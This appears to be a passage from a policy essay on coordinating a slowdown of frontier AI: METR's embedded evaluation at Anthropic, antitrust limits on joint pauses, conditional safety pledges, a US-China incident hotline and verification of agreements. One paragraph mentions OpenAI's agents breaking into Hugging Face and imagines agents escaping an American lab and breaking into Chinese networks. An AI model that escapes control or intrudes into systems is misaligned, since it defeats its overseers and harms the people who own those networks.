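Embedded evaluation has progressed further than any other part of the plan. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR access much like an employee's and was also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings,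 but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies.

METR published its first results under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

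Access like this can also reveal disagreements about when to slow down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An agreement to pause at such a threshold could break down if the parties disagreed about whether a model had reached it.

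Other companies' support for pacing has mostly been verbal. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the idea in September, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI as also wanting to pace. The White House accord signed that month goes some way toward the first step of Amodei's plan. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump told reporters that the voluntary accord was morally binding.

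Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers, and thinks they are more likely to do so if Anthropic is in the lead. But by staying in the lead, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate, so he thinks copying them wouldn't make up for the extra speed.

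### Whether pacing protects the leaders

A common objection to pacing is that it would protect the companies already ahead. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give leading developers more time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. A smaller company might see this as a reason to refuse. If every developer slowed down equally, their ranking would stay the same, and the leaders would face less pressure from the companies behind them.

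How the US government makes the rules could add to this suspicion. It met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House in August and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rules were not public and that smaller developers were unhappy. Outside audits and teams of evaluators also take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of Anthropic's or Google's.

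The design of a speed limit could reduce the problem. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the state of the art. If a law worked the same way, a company that was behind could develop at full speed until it caught up, so the rule would burden the leaders more than their challengers. But the leaders would have the same reason to fear pacing as they have to fear stopping alone.

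### What competition law allows

US competition law might prevent the leading American companies from pausing together, even if they wanted to. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm to competition, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like such an agreement, because the companies would be promising not to develop or release products.

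Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. The table also includes a pause required by law, which Felstead considers separately.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Would a company have to pause if a rival's model failed? |
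|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | No |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because the contracts together might work like an agreement between the companies | Yes, if its contract required it |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High | Yes |
| A law requires every company to pause | Low, because the companies are obeying the law | Yes, if the law required it |

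The features that would let companies rely on a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help prove in court that they had made an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause made the public safer might not help. In a case about professional engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition would endanger public safety. A court might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but the companies could spend years in litigation before finding out. If they lost, they might have to pay triple the damages.

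*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise describes real concern inside the companies that cooperating would attract regulators' attention. Felstead thinks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by saying which kinds of safety coordination they would allow. An act of Congress would be a cleaner solution, though Felstead saw no sign in June that one was coming. Amodei's November proposals would rely on such an act. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every company, none would need its competitors to promise to wait.

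### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the best-known promise to stop in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* still quoted the clause as a commitment in November 2025.

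OpenAI and Anthropic compete as hard as ever, whatever the current formal status of OpenAI's charter pledge to stop competing with a rival and assist it. For the pledge to apply, OpenAI would have to decide that the rival was close to building AGI, ahead of OpenAI, careful enough and committed to the right values. OpenAI has an interest in concluding that at least one condition has not been met, and no outsider can overrule it.

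Anthropic made its conditional offer more recently and wants more in return. In the essay that Felstead discusses, the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. It wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. None of this is in place, so for now the offer doesn't require Anthropic to do anything.

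Some company safety policies also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it won't add much to the overall risk. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It replaced this in February 2026, TIME reported, with a promise to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

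These conditions are understandable, since a company that stops alone may just lose its place. But they make each company's restraint depend on its least careful rival. If Anthropic believes OpenAI is ahead, its promise to delay may not apply, and if OpenAI sees a rival taking fewer precautions, it may relax its own safeguards.

### What the United States and China agreed

In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue and incident channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the agreement they announced did not limit its development or divide its benefits.

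ABC News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs on the countries' fundamental differences. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Writing after that summit, Amodei praised the White House for the incident hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, both from September.

A hotline doesn't require either side to slow down, but it could still be useful in a race where one side might mistake an accident for an attack. If a group of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese networks, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the American government could use the hotline to explain what had happened before China retaliated.

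Neither China nor the United States has publicly offered terms that would end the race if the other accepted them. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and said it was willing to share its experience and products with other countries. The proposal would spread some of the benefits of AI but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops it. The United States has offered talks while continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips.

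American companies have not suggested easing that pressure. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should protect their lead in computing power and avoid helping China catch up. Amodei wants to coordinate on safety while keeping the export controls. To Beijing, a joint slowdown on these terms might look like a request to stay six months behind, with fewer chips, in return for a safer world. China might accept that if it feared a disaster enough, but it would have more reason to agree if the offer also included chips, technology or a share of future benefits.

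Amodei's plan starts with companies in democracies and brings in China later. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on the scale he describes would also affect countries outside the coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next major advance in capability, and an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. This would give more of the people at risk a say. But the United States and China would have to let the body inspect their most valuable laboratories, and neither has shown any willingness to do so.

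### What inspectors could check

Some parts of a settlement would be much easier to check than others.

| Possible term | What outsiders could check today | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling a model | Whether customers can still use it | Continued use inside the company |
| Follow agreed safety practices | A company's tools and records, if it lets evaluators in | Anything the company hides from them |
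| Wait before using a new model for research | Records of how employees used it | Use that the company did not record |
| Stop large training runs | The size of known data centers and, roughly, how much power they use | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Stop research into better training methods | Very little | Work by small teams with few chips |
| Share the benefits of future AI | Nothing yet | The benefits don't exist yet |

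A complete halt to large training runs might be easier to verify than a slower pace. Any large run that inspectors found would violate a halt, but if developers had only agreed to slow down, inspectors would also have to judge whether the run was too large or the resulting model too capable. Companies already disagree about how to measure capability, and better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips.

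*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six ways governments could eventually check rules on large-scale AI development. Three depend on technology, namely security features built into AI chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them. The other three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. If several independent methods were in use, a government would have to defeat all of them at once to cheat. However, engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

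According to Fortune, the researchers who signed the July 2026 open letter wanted tools of this kind to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and they wanted other countries to help build them.

Hidden sites would remain a problem even if the devices worked. Suppose inspectors never raise false alarms, and a government thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or break a promise to stop. If inspectors catch 90% of violations, a clean report lowers the chance that the rival is cheating from 50% to 9%. If a cheating rival would move its work to a secret site, where inspectors catch only 10% of violations, a clean report lowers that chance only to 47%.

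Inspections can also reveal the secrets behind a company's or country's strength, which is the problem Japan had with Russia before the war of 1904. An evaluator needs to see a company's training methods to judge how fast it is moving, but a rival could use the same information to catch up. Anthropic tries to solve this by letting METR see the evidence and publish its conclusions while leaving most of the evidence out. This may satisfy other American companies, which could let the same evaluators inspect them. The Chinese government, however, would have to trust an American nonprofit's conclusions about an American company without being allowed to see the evidence behind them.
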